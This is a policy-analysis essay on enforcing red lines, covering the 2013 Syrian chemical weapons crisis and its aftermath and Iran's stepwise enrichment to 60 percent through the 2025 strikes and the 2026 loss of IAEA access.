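Britain was the first to drop out. Prime Minister David Cameron recalled Parliament and asked it to support military action in principle, promising a second vote before British forces joined any attack. On 29 August the House of Commons rejected the motion by 285 votes to 272. Many members referred to 2003, when Parliament had backed a war in Iraq on intelligence that proved false. The law did not require Cameron to seek Parliament's approval, but he accepted the result at once.

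American warships were in position in the eastern Mediterranean, and most of Obama's advisers expected a strike that weekend. On the evening of 30 August, after a walk with his chief of staff, Obama told them he would seek a vote in Congress first. Announcing this the next day, he said he had decided that the United States should strike and believed he had the authority to order it without Congress, but that the country would be stronger if Congress voted. Congress was in recess until 9 September.

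France was ready to attack that same night. According to later French press accounts, the air force had prepared its aircraft and chosen its targets when Obama telephoned President François Hollande, a few hours before the planned strike, to say that he would wait. The French constitution did not require Hollande to hold a vote first, but he would not strike without the Americans. For the next two weeks, his government was publicly committed to an attack whose date depended on the US House of Representatives.

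On 4 September 2013, a Senate committee approved a limited strike by ten votes to seven, but newspaper counts of the House found far more members leaning against it than for it. At a press conference in Stockholm the same day, Obama tried to spread the responsibility. "My credibility is not on the line," he said. He argued that the credibility at stake belonged to the international community and to Congress, because the world had banned chemical weapons and he had not invented the rule. *Two Red Lines* (2013), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, set these remarks beside those of August 2012. Obama was right that the ban was not his invention, but his own warning had added a threat to it, and by September other governments were waiting for him to act on that threat.

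On 9 September a reporter in London asked John Kerry, the secretary of state, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but was not about to do it. The State Department said Kerry had been speaking rhetorically. Within hours the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, proposed that Syria put its weapons under international control, an idea that Obama and Vladimir Putin had already discussed. The Syrian foreign minister, who was in Moscow, welcomed the proposal. Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote.

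Kerry and Lavrov agreed on a framework in Geneva on 14 September. Syria would list its weapons within a week, admit inspectors and give everything up by the middle of 2014. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. On 27 September the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, approved a destruction plan, and the Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2118, adopted unanimously (UN News, 2026).

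That resolution contained a trigger. If Syria broke the terms, or if anybody in Syria used chemical weapons, the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to order sanctions or force. But any such measure would need a further resolution, which Russia could veto. The United States had wanted an automatic penalty but accepted the requirement for another vote.

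### What the deal removed, and chlorine

Inspectors and several navies removed Syria's declared stock of chemical agents while the country was at war. Arms Control Today's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* gives the total as 1,308 metric tons. Syria missed several intermediate deadlines, and the last shipment left on 23 June 2014. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous material at sea, and companies in several countries destroyed the rest. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that nothing from the removed stock remains and that inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. Air strikes could not have done this, because bombing a tank of sarin may spread the contents over people living nearby, so American planners did not expect to hit the stocks themselves.

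The agreement did not cover chlorine, which Syria needed to purify water, according to WJCT's *More Than 300 Chemical Attacks Launched During Syrian Civil War, Study Says*. The convention does not require members to declare or surrender ordinary supplies of chlorine, but it forbids anyone to use it as a weapon. By April 2014, when part of the declared stock had yet to leave the country, helicopters were dropping barrels of chlorine on opposition towns in the north. In Altman and Miller's terms, the line was incomplete, because a government that had just handed over its sarin could keep gassing people with a chemical it was allowed to own.

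When chemical attacks resumed, this time with chlorine, the United States did not renew its threat of force. The State Department said that chlorine attacks would violate the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2015 Obama told reporters that chlorine had not historically been listed as a chemical weapon, although its use as one was prohibited. The Security Council condemned the use of chlorine that March and again warned of measures under Chapter VII. It also set up a joint investigation with the OPCW, which blamed the Syrian air force for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015. When Western governments proposed sanctions on that basis in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them, so the Council could not act on a breach that its own investigation had confirmed and attributed. Later that year Russia also vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

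*Nowhere to Hide* (2019), by Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a research institute in Berlin, gives the fullest count of the chemical attacks. It identifies at least 336 and attributes about 98 percent to Assad's government and the rest to the Islamic State group. Schneider and Lütkefend drew on reports by aid organisations, monitoring groups, local administrations, international bodies, private firms and the media, and checked each incident against other available information, according to WHYY's *More than 300 chemical attacks launched during Syrian Civil War, study says*. They graded the incidents by the strength of the evidence. By May 2020 GPPi had collected 519 reports and rated 349 of them as credibly substantiated, established or comprehensively confirmed.

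This test is looser than that of the OPCW, whose fact-finding teams take samples and interview witnesses themselves where they can, and have found use or likely use in about twenty cases. Many of the GPPi incidents were small and had no laboratory result. But only governments flew helicopters over Syria, so a gas cylinder dropped from one is fairly easy to attribute. Schneider and Lütkefend suspect that the real number of incidents is higher than their count.

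The average monthly rate of chemical attacks hardly changed after Ghouta. The count covers 74 months, according to The National Interest's *A New Report Claims There Has Been Over 300 Chemical Weapons Attacks*. The eight months before Ghouta make up about 11 percent of that time and contain about 10 percent of the attacks. So although about 90 percent of the attacks came after Ghouta, that share doesn't show that the deal made things worse.

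The gas used did change, mainly to chlorine, which accounts for 91.5 percent of the attacks in the study. Chlorine is much less deadly than sarin, and Assad's forces used it alongside ordinary bombs, partly to drive people out of cellars where the bombs could not reach them. The deal probably saved many lives by taking away most of the sarin, but it did not stop the gas attacks.

### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

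Assad's government had also kept some sarin. On 4 April 2017 it dropped a sarin bomb on Khan Shaykhun, a town in the north-west, and killed more than eighty people. President Trump, who as a private citizen in 2013 had urged Obama not to attack Syria, ordered a strike within three days. Two American destroyers fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat air base, which the United States said the aircraft had flown from. American officers warned the Russians, who had people at the base, and Syrian planes were using the runway again soon afterwards. Trump consulted neither Congress nor the Security Council.

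The strike had some effect. In June the White House said it had seen preparations for another chemical attack at Shayrat and warned Assad of severe consequences if he carried it out. No attack followed, and the defence secretary, James Mattis, said the Syrians seemed to have taken the warning seriously. There is no record of a later sarin attack on the scale of Khan Shaykhun. But chlorine attacks continued through the winter, including one at Saraqib in February 2018, which the OPCW attributed to the Syrian air force in April 2021. Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021) reported that the UN's disarmament chief briefed the Security Council on the finding in May.

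On 7 April 2018, a year after the Shayrat strike, a helicopter dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma, the last opposition-held town in eastern Ghouta, killing 43 people by the OPCW's later count. Russia and Syria said that rescue workers had staged the scene. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at a research centre in Damascus and two storage sites near Homs that they linked to the chemical programme. They again took care to avoid hitting Russian forces.

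Within a day or so of the attack, the rebels in Douma agreed to leave, and government forces held the town by the time the missiles landed. The three governments could punish the use of gas, but they were not going to reverse what Assad had won with it, and he may well have thought the gain was worth the strikes.

Reports of chemical attacks became rare after the April 2018 strike, which its supporters can fairly cite in its favor. But Assad also had less use for gas, because his forces had retaken most of the territory they were fighting over, and a truce arranged by Russia and Turkey held back the offensive on the largest area that remained. The United States accused him of another chlorine attack in May 2019 and did not strike. Because the fighting was dying down around the time of the 2018 strike, it is unclear how much each contributed to the decline in reported attacks.

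Schneider and Lütkefend thought the strikes had hit the wrong targets. The strikes hit an air base, a laboratory and a storehouse, but chlorine barrels need neither laboratories nor special storage. They recommended that governments target the military units responsible for the attacks, above all the helicopter fleet that dropped both chemical and conventional barrel bombs. Syria would then have lost more military capacity for each chemical attack, and might have done less conventional bombing too. But this would also have meant striking bases where Russian personnel worked, and would have brought the United States much closer to joining the war. The strikes were kept small partly to avoid that.

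### What the inspectors have found since Assad fell

OPCW inspectors doubted Syria's declaration from the start. By 2021 the government had amended it 17 times, and 20 questions remained open, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The organisation was slow to penalise Syria. In July 2020, after its investigators had attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force, its council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it was hiding. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the member states suspended its voting rights.

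Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let OPCW inspectors in. The inspectors knew of 26 declared sites and had information about more than 100 others. At one site they found decaying buried barrels, and samples from them contained two chemical warfare agents. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders went missing from a site that the authorities had reported, and the army opened an investigation. In May 2026, an OPCW team found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets that Assad's government had never disclosed, along with thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared sites in the centre and the northern coastal area.

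In June, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (session covered in United Nations, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). Britain called the find further proof that Assad had set out to deceive, while Russia's delegate said that the inspectors were assigning blame too quickly. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian monitoring group, described the 2013 declaration as a deliberate fraud in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026) and wrote that the OPCW had confirmed this. The OPCW itself said only that the declaration could not be considered accurate and complete.

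Syria amended its declaration again in June 2026, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, a chemical used to make nerve agents and a number of munitions. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified since 2014, according to the transcript in United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The American delegate told the Security Council that the bombs were similar to those used on Khan Shaykhun in 2017. They are proof of concealment, but they were empty and do not show that Assad kept a large stock of nerve agent to put in them. The OPCW's member states had restored Syria's rights in July, and Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reported in October that 18 suspects, including senior officers, were in custody. In early November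 an OPCW team identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported. Syria's ambassador to the organisation, Mohamad Katoub, had already told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration ever to be possible.

The deal removed a very large stock but left a hidden programme in place. Inspectors suspected this by 2014 but could prove little until a different government gave them access.

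### Was it a failure?

Obama's critics say he lost his nerve. He had issued a warning, Assad had ignored it very publicly, and the ships were in place. Many critics, including former members of his own administration, think a strike would have weakened Assad when he was vulnerable and made him more hesitant to use gas again. Some also make the separate claim that the retreat emboldened other governments.

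The argument depends on what a strike would have achieved. Obama planned a limited one, and Kerry promised on the day of his London remark that it would be "unbelievably small". The closest comparison is with the strikes of 2017 and 2018. After the first of them, Assad became more careful with sarin but kept using chlorine. The comparison is imperfect because Russian aircraft were not based in Syria until 2015, so in 2013 the Americans and French would not have had to work around them and might have hit more targets. But nobody has explained how a few days of missile strikes would have removed 1,300 tons of chemicals.

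Obama made that case himself. He told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg in 2016 that he was very proud of his decision to pull back, and that bombing someone to prove you are willing to is about the worst reason to use force. He argued that a strike would have left the weapons in Assad's hands and let him boast of having survived it. Events since the deal have both strengthened and weakened this defence. The Islamic State group overran much of eastern Syria in 2014, and the state collapsed within two weeks in 2024. Either event would have been far more dangerous with the full stock still in the country. But the Obama administration presented the deal as having eliminated Syria's declared chemical weapons, and Syria's declaration proved to be incomplete. Later retellings often dropped the word "declared".

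The threat of force also produced the deal. Syria joined the convention under Russian and American pressure, to avert air strikes, according to an agency report in the Hindustan Times, *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. That counts as enforcement by the definition used here, since Obama used the threat after a crossing to reverse part of it. A 2020 article by Wyn Bowen, Jeffrey Knopf and Matthew Moran in the journal Security Studies examines why the threat worked when Obama's earlier warning had failed to prevent the attack. They reject what they call "resolve plus bombs", the idea that a threat succeeds if the government making it is determined and well armed enough. American power was much the same at the time of the attack in August and the deal in September. They give much of the credit for the change to Russia, which had influence in Damascus and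 its own reasons to prevent an American attack.

The demand had also become easier to meet. In 2012, Obama had warned Assad not to use a weapon that Assad thought he needed in his fight for survival, while also telling him to step down. The Geneva terms required him to give up a stock that had become a danger to him, on a fixed timetable, and the disarmament depended on his cooperation. In Schelling's terms, the threat now came with a promise worth having. But other governments had a reason to deal with Assad for as long as the chemicals were leaving, and he could go on killing people by other means.

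Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, and Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, argue in *The Thick Red Line* (2017) that the American policy, wise or not, was "bungled" in its execution and did unnecessary harm to relations with France. The United States, France and Britain had tried for years to coordinate their warnings to Assad. When he ignored the warnings, the three had no common procedure for deciding on a response, and each improvised.

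This criticism is hard to answer, because it holds whether or not a strike would have worked. Both leaders had defensible reasons for their decisions. Cameron wanted Parliament's consent after Iraq, and Obama did not want to start another war on his own authority. But both asked for approval only after they had publicly committed themselves, and neither knew whether he would get it. Obama could have gone to Congress when he spoke of a red line a year before Ghouta, or when his government declared it crossed in June 2013. By the time he did, Assad, Hollande and most of Washington already expected a strike.

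## Iran: passing 20 and 60 percent enrichment in steps

Iran moved towards weapons-grade uranium over fifteen years and announced most of the steps in advance, whereas Syria's sarin attack on Ghouta happened on a single morning. Iran raised enrichment from under 5 percent to 20 percent in 2010 and to 60 percent in 2021. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its plants, it had enough 60 percent uranium for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran has always said that its programme is peaceful. Other governments objected at every step and sometimes imposed sanctions, but they got a step reversed only once, in 2013.

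### Why the percentages mislead

A country that has enriched uranium to 20 percent uranium-235 has done most of the work of reaching 90 percent. Centrifuges enrich uranium by removing the heavier and far more common isotope, uranium-238, and most of it has to be removed before the uranium reaches 20 percent.

In *Nuclear Iran* (2012), Henderson and Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's former head of inspections, counted atoms to show why 20 percent enrichment is most of the way to 90 percent. Of every thousand atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. Centrifuges must remove 965 of the uranium-238 atoms to reach 20 percent, but only 27 more to reach 90 percent.

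The atom count slightly overstates early progress, because each atom removed late takes more effort than one removed early. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, which depend only on how much uranium is sorted and how thoroughly. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, by the physicist John Holdren, gives an example in these units. Making a kilogram of 93 percent uranium takes about 202 units from natural uranium, but only 58 from the 5 percent uranium that power reactors burn, so 71 percent of the work is already done once the reactor fuel is made.

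| Enrichment level | Uranium-238 atoms left for every 7 of uranium-235 | Share of the work towards weapons grade already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent (natural) | 993 | None |
| 5 percent | 133 | About 70 percent |
| 20 percent | 28 | About 90 percent |
| 60 percent | About 5 | 97 percent or more |
| 90 percent | About 1 | All, or nearly all |

The figure for 20 percent comes from Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group (Davenport (2021), in *Iran Enriches Uranium to Higher Levels*). For 60 percent, Holdren puts the share of the enrichment work already done at 97 percent. The physicist Robert Goldston puts it at 99 percent for Iran's actual stock, since Iran had spent about 55,330 units of work on its 60 percent uranium and needed only 564 more to take all of it to 90 percent (Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*).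 The two estimates differ mainly because Goldston's total fits a process that leaves much more uranium-235 in the waste, which takes less work but yields less weapons-grade material.

An enrichment level therefore means little unless the quantity is also known. A few grams at 60 percent are too little for a bomb, while several tons at 5 percent can supply an arsenal if the country has enough centrifuges. Holdren estimates that Iran could have made four or five bombs of 10 to 15 kilotons from its 60 percent stock without enriching it further, although they would have been too heavy for a missile.

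### From 20 percent to the 2015 deal

The first international limit on Iranian enrichment was zero. After the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions when it refused. Iran kept enriching to under 5 percent, so by 2010 it had exceeded that limit for years.

On 8 February 2010, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it would produce uranium enriched to "less than 20%" to fuel a research reactor in Tehran (IAEA 2010). The reactor makes medical isotopes and runs on fuel enriched to about 19.75 percent. The IAEA classes uranium below 20 percent as low-enriched, so Iran could enrich uranium almost to that limit and say it had stayed on the civilian side. Within three days, its centrifuges had reached 19.8 percent. On 14 February, it moved about 1,950 kilograms of low-enriched uranium,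 more than 90 percent of what it had made since 2007, to the plant doing this enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Raising Uranium-Enrichment Level* (2010).

Enriching to 20 percent was dangerous because of the stock Iran would build up. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2010) calculated in the summer of 2010 that about 130 kilograms at 20 percent would cut Iran's time to a bomb by more than half. In June the Security Council adopted a fourth round of sanctions, and by 2012 the United States and the European Union had imposed much tougher measures on Iran's oil sales and banks. The Associated Press (2021) reported that Israel came close to bombing Iran's enrichment plants. Iran kept enriching to 20 percent for almost four years despite this pressure.

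On 27 September 2012 Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. Marks on the bomb at 70 and 90 percent showed progress towards a weapon. He said Iran had passed the first with its low-enriched uranium and would reach the second by the following summer at the latest, when it would have enough medium-enriched uranium to begin the last stage. He said the world had to stop Iran before then. Many listeners thought the 90 percent mark referred to uranium enrichment, because weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90 percent. Henderson and Heinonen thought he had "largely failed" to explain the problem.

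The line did rest on a quantity, though. Analysts generally put it at around 240 kilograms of 20 percent uranium in gas form, which centrifuges can enrich further. Iran had produced nearly that much by the time of the speech, but it had also been converting some of the gas to solid oxide for reactor fuel. In November 2012 the IAEA counted 233 kilograms produced and 135 still in gas form. By August 2013 the figures were about 370 and 186. Counting everything Iran had produced would have put it over the line within weeks of the speech, but the amount in gas form never reached the line.

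Henderson and Heinonen warned that Iran could turn the fuel back into gas within a few months. Still, the stock grew fast yet stayed below the limit for more than a year, which suggests that Iranian officials were keeping track of it. Netanyahu's warning was not the only reason, since Iran had begun the conversion before he spoke and needed some of the fuel. Iran also installed thousands more centrifuges in the meantime, which the limit did not cover, a gap that Lebovic saw in this kind of limit.

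The United States never adopted his line. President Obama had promised to stop Iran from getting a weapon, and Henderson and Heinonen noted that this left him more room to negotiate than Israel, which wanted to prevent even the ability to make one. His negotiators used that room in an interim agreement of 24 November 2013, in which Iran promised to stop enriching above 5 percent, dilute half of its 20 percent uranium and convert the rest to oxide in return for limited sanctions relief. By July 2014 Iran had no uranium gas enriched to 20 percent left.

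Like the Syrian deal two months earlier, this counts as enforcement after a crossing. But the governments applying the pressure had demanded no enrichment at all, and they now accepted some. Schelling's point about retreats explains why this concession may have been necessary, since Iran needed to see where the demands would end.

Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015. It capped enrichment at 3.67 percent for fifteen years and the stock at 300 kilograms of uranium gas at that level. It allowed only 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type at Natanz, and it barred enrichment at Fordow, the plant Iran had built inside a mountain near Qom, until 2031. Inspectors got daily access to the enrichment plants and could monitor centrifuge production. In exchange, the other governments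 lifted or suspended most of the sanctions tied to the nuclear programme.

Because a cap on enrichment percentage is weak by itself, the 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's enrichment levels, uranium stockpile and centrifuges at once. Together these limits kept Iran's breakout time at about a year, up from two or three months in 2013. Before the end of 2015, Iran had shipped about eleven tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia.

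### After the American withdrawal

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits one at a time, saying it would return to them if the sanctions were lifted.

In the summer of 2019 Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram cap on low-enriched uranium and began enriching to 4.5 percent. In September it went beyond the limits on research with advanced centrifuges, and in November it restarted enrichment at Fordow. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges. By November 2020 its stock of low-enriched uranium was more than twelve times the cap, and its breakout time had fallen to about three months, according to estimates quoted in The Iran Primer (2021), a publication of the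 United States Institute of Peace. The three European governments protested and opened the agreement's dispute procedure, without result. The Trump administration added sanctions to those it had already restored.

Iran moved to 20 percent enrichment after Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led its earlier weapons work, was assassinated in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel. Its parliament passed a law requiring the production of 120 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium a year. President Hassan Rouhani opposed the law because he thought it would obstruct diplomacy. On 7 December Britain, France and Germany warned Iran not to carry it out if Iran was "serious about preserving a space for diplomacy". On 4 January 2021 Iran began enriching to 20 percent at Fordow.

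The Trump administration, with two weeks left in office, called this "nuclear extortion". Netanyahu said it proved that Iran intended to make nuclear weapons. The Europeans said the step had no credible civilian purpose. A spokesman for the European Union called it regrettable and promised to "redouble our efforts to preserve the agreement". China urged everyone to press the United States to return to the deal. None of them imposed a new penalty for the step itself.

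On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Iran again blamed Israel, and within a week it was enriching to 60 percent. It said the uranium could fuel ships or submarines, though Davenport (2021), in *Iran's Nuclear Progress*, saw no sign of a serious effort to build such vessels. American and Iranian diplomats had begun indirect talks in Vienna a few days before the explosion, and the talks continued after it. By November Iran held 114 kilograms at 20 percent and 18 kilograms at 60, and its breakout time was about a month.

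Meanwhile, inspectors were losing the ability to monitor parts of the programme. In February 2021 Iran had stopped giving them the extra access it had agreed to and withheld the recordings from their cameras. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised it, Iran had the agency's monitoring equipment removed from several sites, and allowed only some of it back in 2023. The agency could still measure the enriched uranium, but it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making.

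In January 2023, inspectors at Fordow took samples that contained particles enriched to nearly 84 percent. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations in the machines. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) reports that the IAEA later verified that Iran had not accumulated uranium above 60 percent. A few particles prove very little, since enrichment can briefly overshoot. In the summer of 2023, officials described to reporters an informal understanding in which Iran would not go past 60 percent. Its output of 60 percent uranium slowed for some months and then recovered.

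Iran is not known to have gone past 60 percent again. If the understanding was as described, the United States had in effect given Iran a limit near the one that Brewer and Miller wanted, and Iran kept to it. As critics of such a line had expected, Iran also piled up uranium below the limit. Its stock at 60 percent was about 182 kilograms in October 2024, 408.6 kilograms on 17 May 2025 and, by the IAEA's estimate, 440.9 kilograms on 13 June, when the bombing began.

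### Why nobody stopped the climb

Small steps are part of the answer, and they fit the summer of 2019 best. The rise from 3.67 to 4.5 percent had little significance for weapons, as Davenport noted, and no government would have gone to war over it. The moves to 20 and 60 percent caused an uproar each time, but they took less enrichment work than the percentages suggest. Most of the work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium had already gone into Iran's tons of 5 percent material, so someone who watched only the enrichment level would have worried too little as that stockpile grew and too much about the move to 60 percent. After April 2021 the steps became small again, because Iran only had to keep making more 60 percent uranium, and no single kilogram between the 18th and the 440th marked an obvious moment to act.

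Iran said that others had broken the agreement first. Mohammad Javad Zarif, then the foreign minister, cited the agreement's paragraph 36, which lets a party that has complained of serious non-performance by another stop carrying out its own commitments. He called Iran's measures "fully reversible" if everyone else complied. The order of events partly supports him. Iran kept to the limits for three years, including a year after the United States had left, and China and Russia treated Washington as the party at fault, which made a joint response much harder. However, Iran first enriched to 20 percent in 2010, before the agreement existed, and it went to 60 percent when the American president wanted to return to the deal. Netanyahu and Trump rejected Iran's justification, but neither used force over enrichment in 2019 or 2020.

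A simpler reason is that Iran had not crossed the American line. Successive presidents had said that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, but none had publicly threatened to attack over 20 or 60 percent enrichment. In the autumn of 2021, after six months of 60 percent enrichment, the head of Israeli military intelligence, Tamir Hayman, called the work "disturbing" but said Iran was not heading for a bomb at that moment and would need two years to build one. A government that believed this could wait without going back on a threat. On this reading, many of the red lines that governments seem to have failed to enforce had never been drawn. This does not explain why governments did so little short of war.

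After 2018 the United States was already trying to stop Iran from selling any oil, so it had few economic penalties left to add when Iran took another step. Iran had adjusted to the existing sanctions, so the threat of them no longer deterred it. The United States had imposed nearly all its penalties before the crossings, for reasons that went well beyond enrichment, whereas Iklé had feared that governments would hesitate to impose them. It then had little to offer Iran for stopping except lifting the sanctions.

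The hope of an agreement also held governments back, at least until 2022. The Europeans' statements in December 2020 and January 2021 both mentioned the opportunity offered by the new US administration. JINSA's *Implications of Iran's Enrichment to 20 Percent* (2021) argued that Iran was exploiting this hope, speeding up its programme to gain more in exchange for returning to the old limits. In September 2021 President Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, warned that the deal would at some stage no longer be worth restoring, but added, "I'm not going to put a date on it". He had good reason not to, since a date would have obliged him to walk away when it passed, but this left Iran without a deadline to fear.

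But this explanation does not apply after the talks collapsed in the autumn of 2022. Iran then had about 62 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the stock almost tripled over the next two years, with no formal negotiations to protect. The Biden administration was occupied with wars in Ukraine and then Gaza, and Iran still had no bomb. A strike would also have risked retaliation by Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran had armed with tens of thousands of rockets.

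By June 2025, attacking Iran had become much less dangerous for Israel. In the autumn of 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed much of the group's arsenal, and in October it damaged Iran's air defences. Iran's enrichment level had been the same for four years, but its stock had grown rapidly, which also gave Israel a reason for haste.

### Were the strikes of June 2025 enforcement?

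In March 2025, Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing talks with a two-month deadline and threatening military action if they failed. Negotiators began meeting on 12 April. In May, when Iran had been enriching uranium for nineteen years, Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said on American television that enrichment was a "very, very clear red line" and that the United States could not accept even 1 percent of an enrichment capability.

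On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, for the first time in almost twenty years. The board cited Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, not its 60 percent enrichment, which the agency's ordinary safeguards do not forbid. Iran responded by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next morning, and Trump pointed out that his sixty-day deadline had expired the day before. American aircraft and missiles struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

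In 2012 Netanyahu drew a red line based on how much enriched uranium Iran held, and Iran passed it in the first half of 2022. It then had roughly enough 60 percent uranium for one bomb, as well as nearly 240 kilograms at 20 percent. Netanyahu was out of office until the end of that December, and after returning he waited another two and a half years to attack. He justified the June 2025 attack on other grounds, saying that Iran had enough material for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

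The older American red line was an Iranian nuclear weapon, and nobody has shown that Iran had crossed it. The strikes fit Trump's ultimatum much better. He had made a demand, set a deadline and threatened force, and he used force after the deadline passed. But the demand was new and required Iran to reverse much of what it had already done, so this was what Schelling called compellence. The two sides had also arranged another round of talks for 15 June. The bombing enforced a two-month-old deadline rather than a limit at 20 or 60 percent, because no American president had publicly set such a limit.

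The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 is even harder to describe as enforcement. Trump has long said that its purpose was to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). But he had also said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the programme, which would have left little to stop. Inspectors could not have disproved that claim, because none had been inside the bombed plants since June 2025. In January the IAEA had warned Iran that it could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material without information and access, but it did not identify a crossed red line in that warning.

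The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the war continues. By late November, 23 American service members had died in it, according to the Pentagon, and talks had produced no limits on enrichment.

The attacks may also have weakened the assurance that a red line gives a country that doesn't cross it. For two decades the United States had told Iran that it would use force if Iran built a bomb, which implied that it might not if Iran stopped short. By American intelligence agencies' own account, Iran did stop short, and it was attacked twice. Its leaders could conclude that restraint brings no safety. Holdren thinks their incentives to build a weapon are "surely greater now" than before the war. Supporters of the strikes would answer that a country with 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium has not stopped in any useful sense, and that waiting for a finished weapon would have meant waiting until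 force was too dangerous to use. That is a strong argument for attacking early, but it is also an argument against the line that American presidents had announced.

### What inspectors can no longer see

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three working enrichment plants. Iran had been adding more than 30 kilograms a month to its 60 percent stock in the months before, and there is no public evidence that it has added any since. Fifteen years of diplomatic protests had never stopped production so abruptly. The 2013 interim deal did stop 20 percent enrichment, with inspectors in the plants who could confirm what became of the uranium.

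Before the attack, IAEA staff were inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily. Inspections stopped when the bombing began, and at the end of June the agency decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, and Iran let inspectors into several undamaged sites. But the European governments restored UN sanctions later that month through the 2015 deal's snapback clause, and in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

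The board's finding of June 2025 had not sent the matter to the Security Council, because a referral required a second vote. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quoted Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who called the referral "an exercise in futility" since Russia and China could block any action. In 2006 both countries had let the Council act after a similar referral. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) noted that this time they joined Iran in a statement that the referral lacked a legal basis. Iran's ambassador to the agency said the bombing had made safe access "materially impossible".

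According to Grossi's report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA cannot establish the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, or of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The agency is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, which is weaker than a finding that Iran has diverted any. In June Grossi said the widespread impression was that the 60 percent stock had stayed near Isfahan, and the agency has said it believes more than 200 kilograms are at one site, but these are informed guesses. In the three months before the November report, inspectors visited only the power reactor at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel. The United States is now offering 20 million dollars for information about Iran's nuclear work.

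The Isfahan enrichment plant shows how the attack and the loss of access are connected. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had arranged to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Some seventeen months later, the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and the agency says it is "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

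These gaps are more serious because 60 percent uranium needs so little further enrichment that a country could bring it to weapons grade in a small space. Goldston calculates that one set of 175 of Iran's better centrifuges could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb every 25 days. Lincy and Milhollin allow about one square metre for each machine, so the set would take up less floor than a tennis court. Holdren considers a case less favourable to Iran, in which it can reach only a quarter of the old stock and 1 percent of its old centrifuges. It could then make enough 93 percent uranium for three bombs in about four and a half months. It would still have to build the weapons, which he says could take from a month to a year. Nobody outside Iran can say publicly whether it has either the uranium or the machines.

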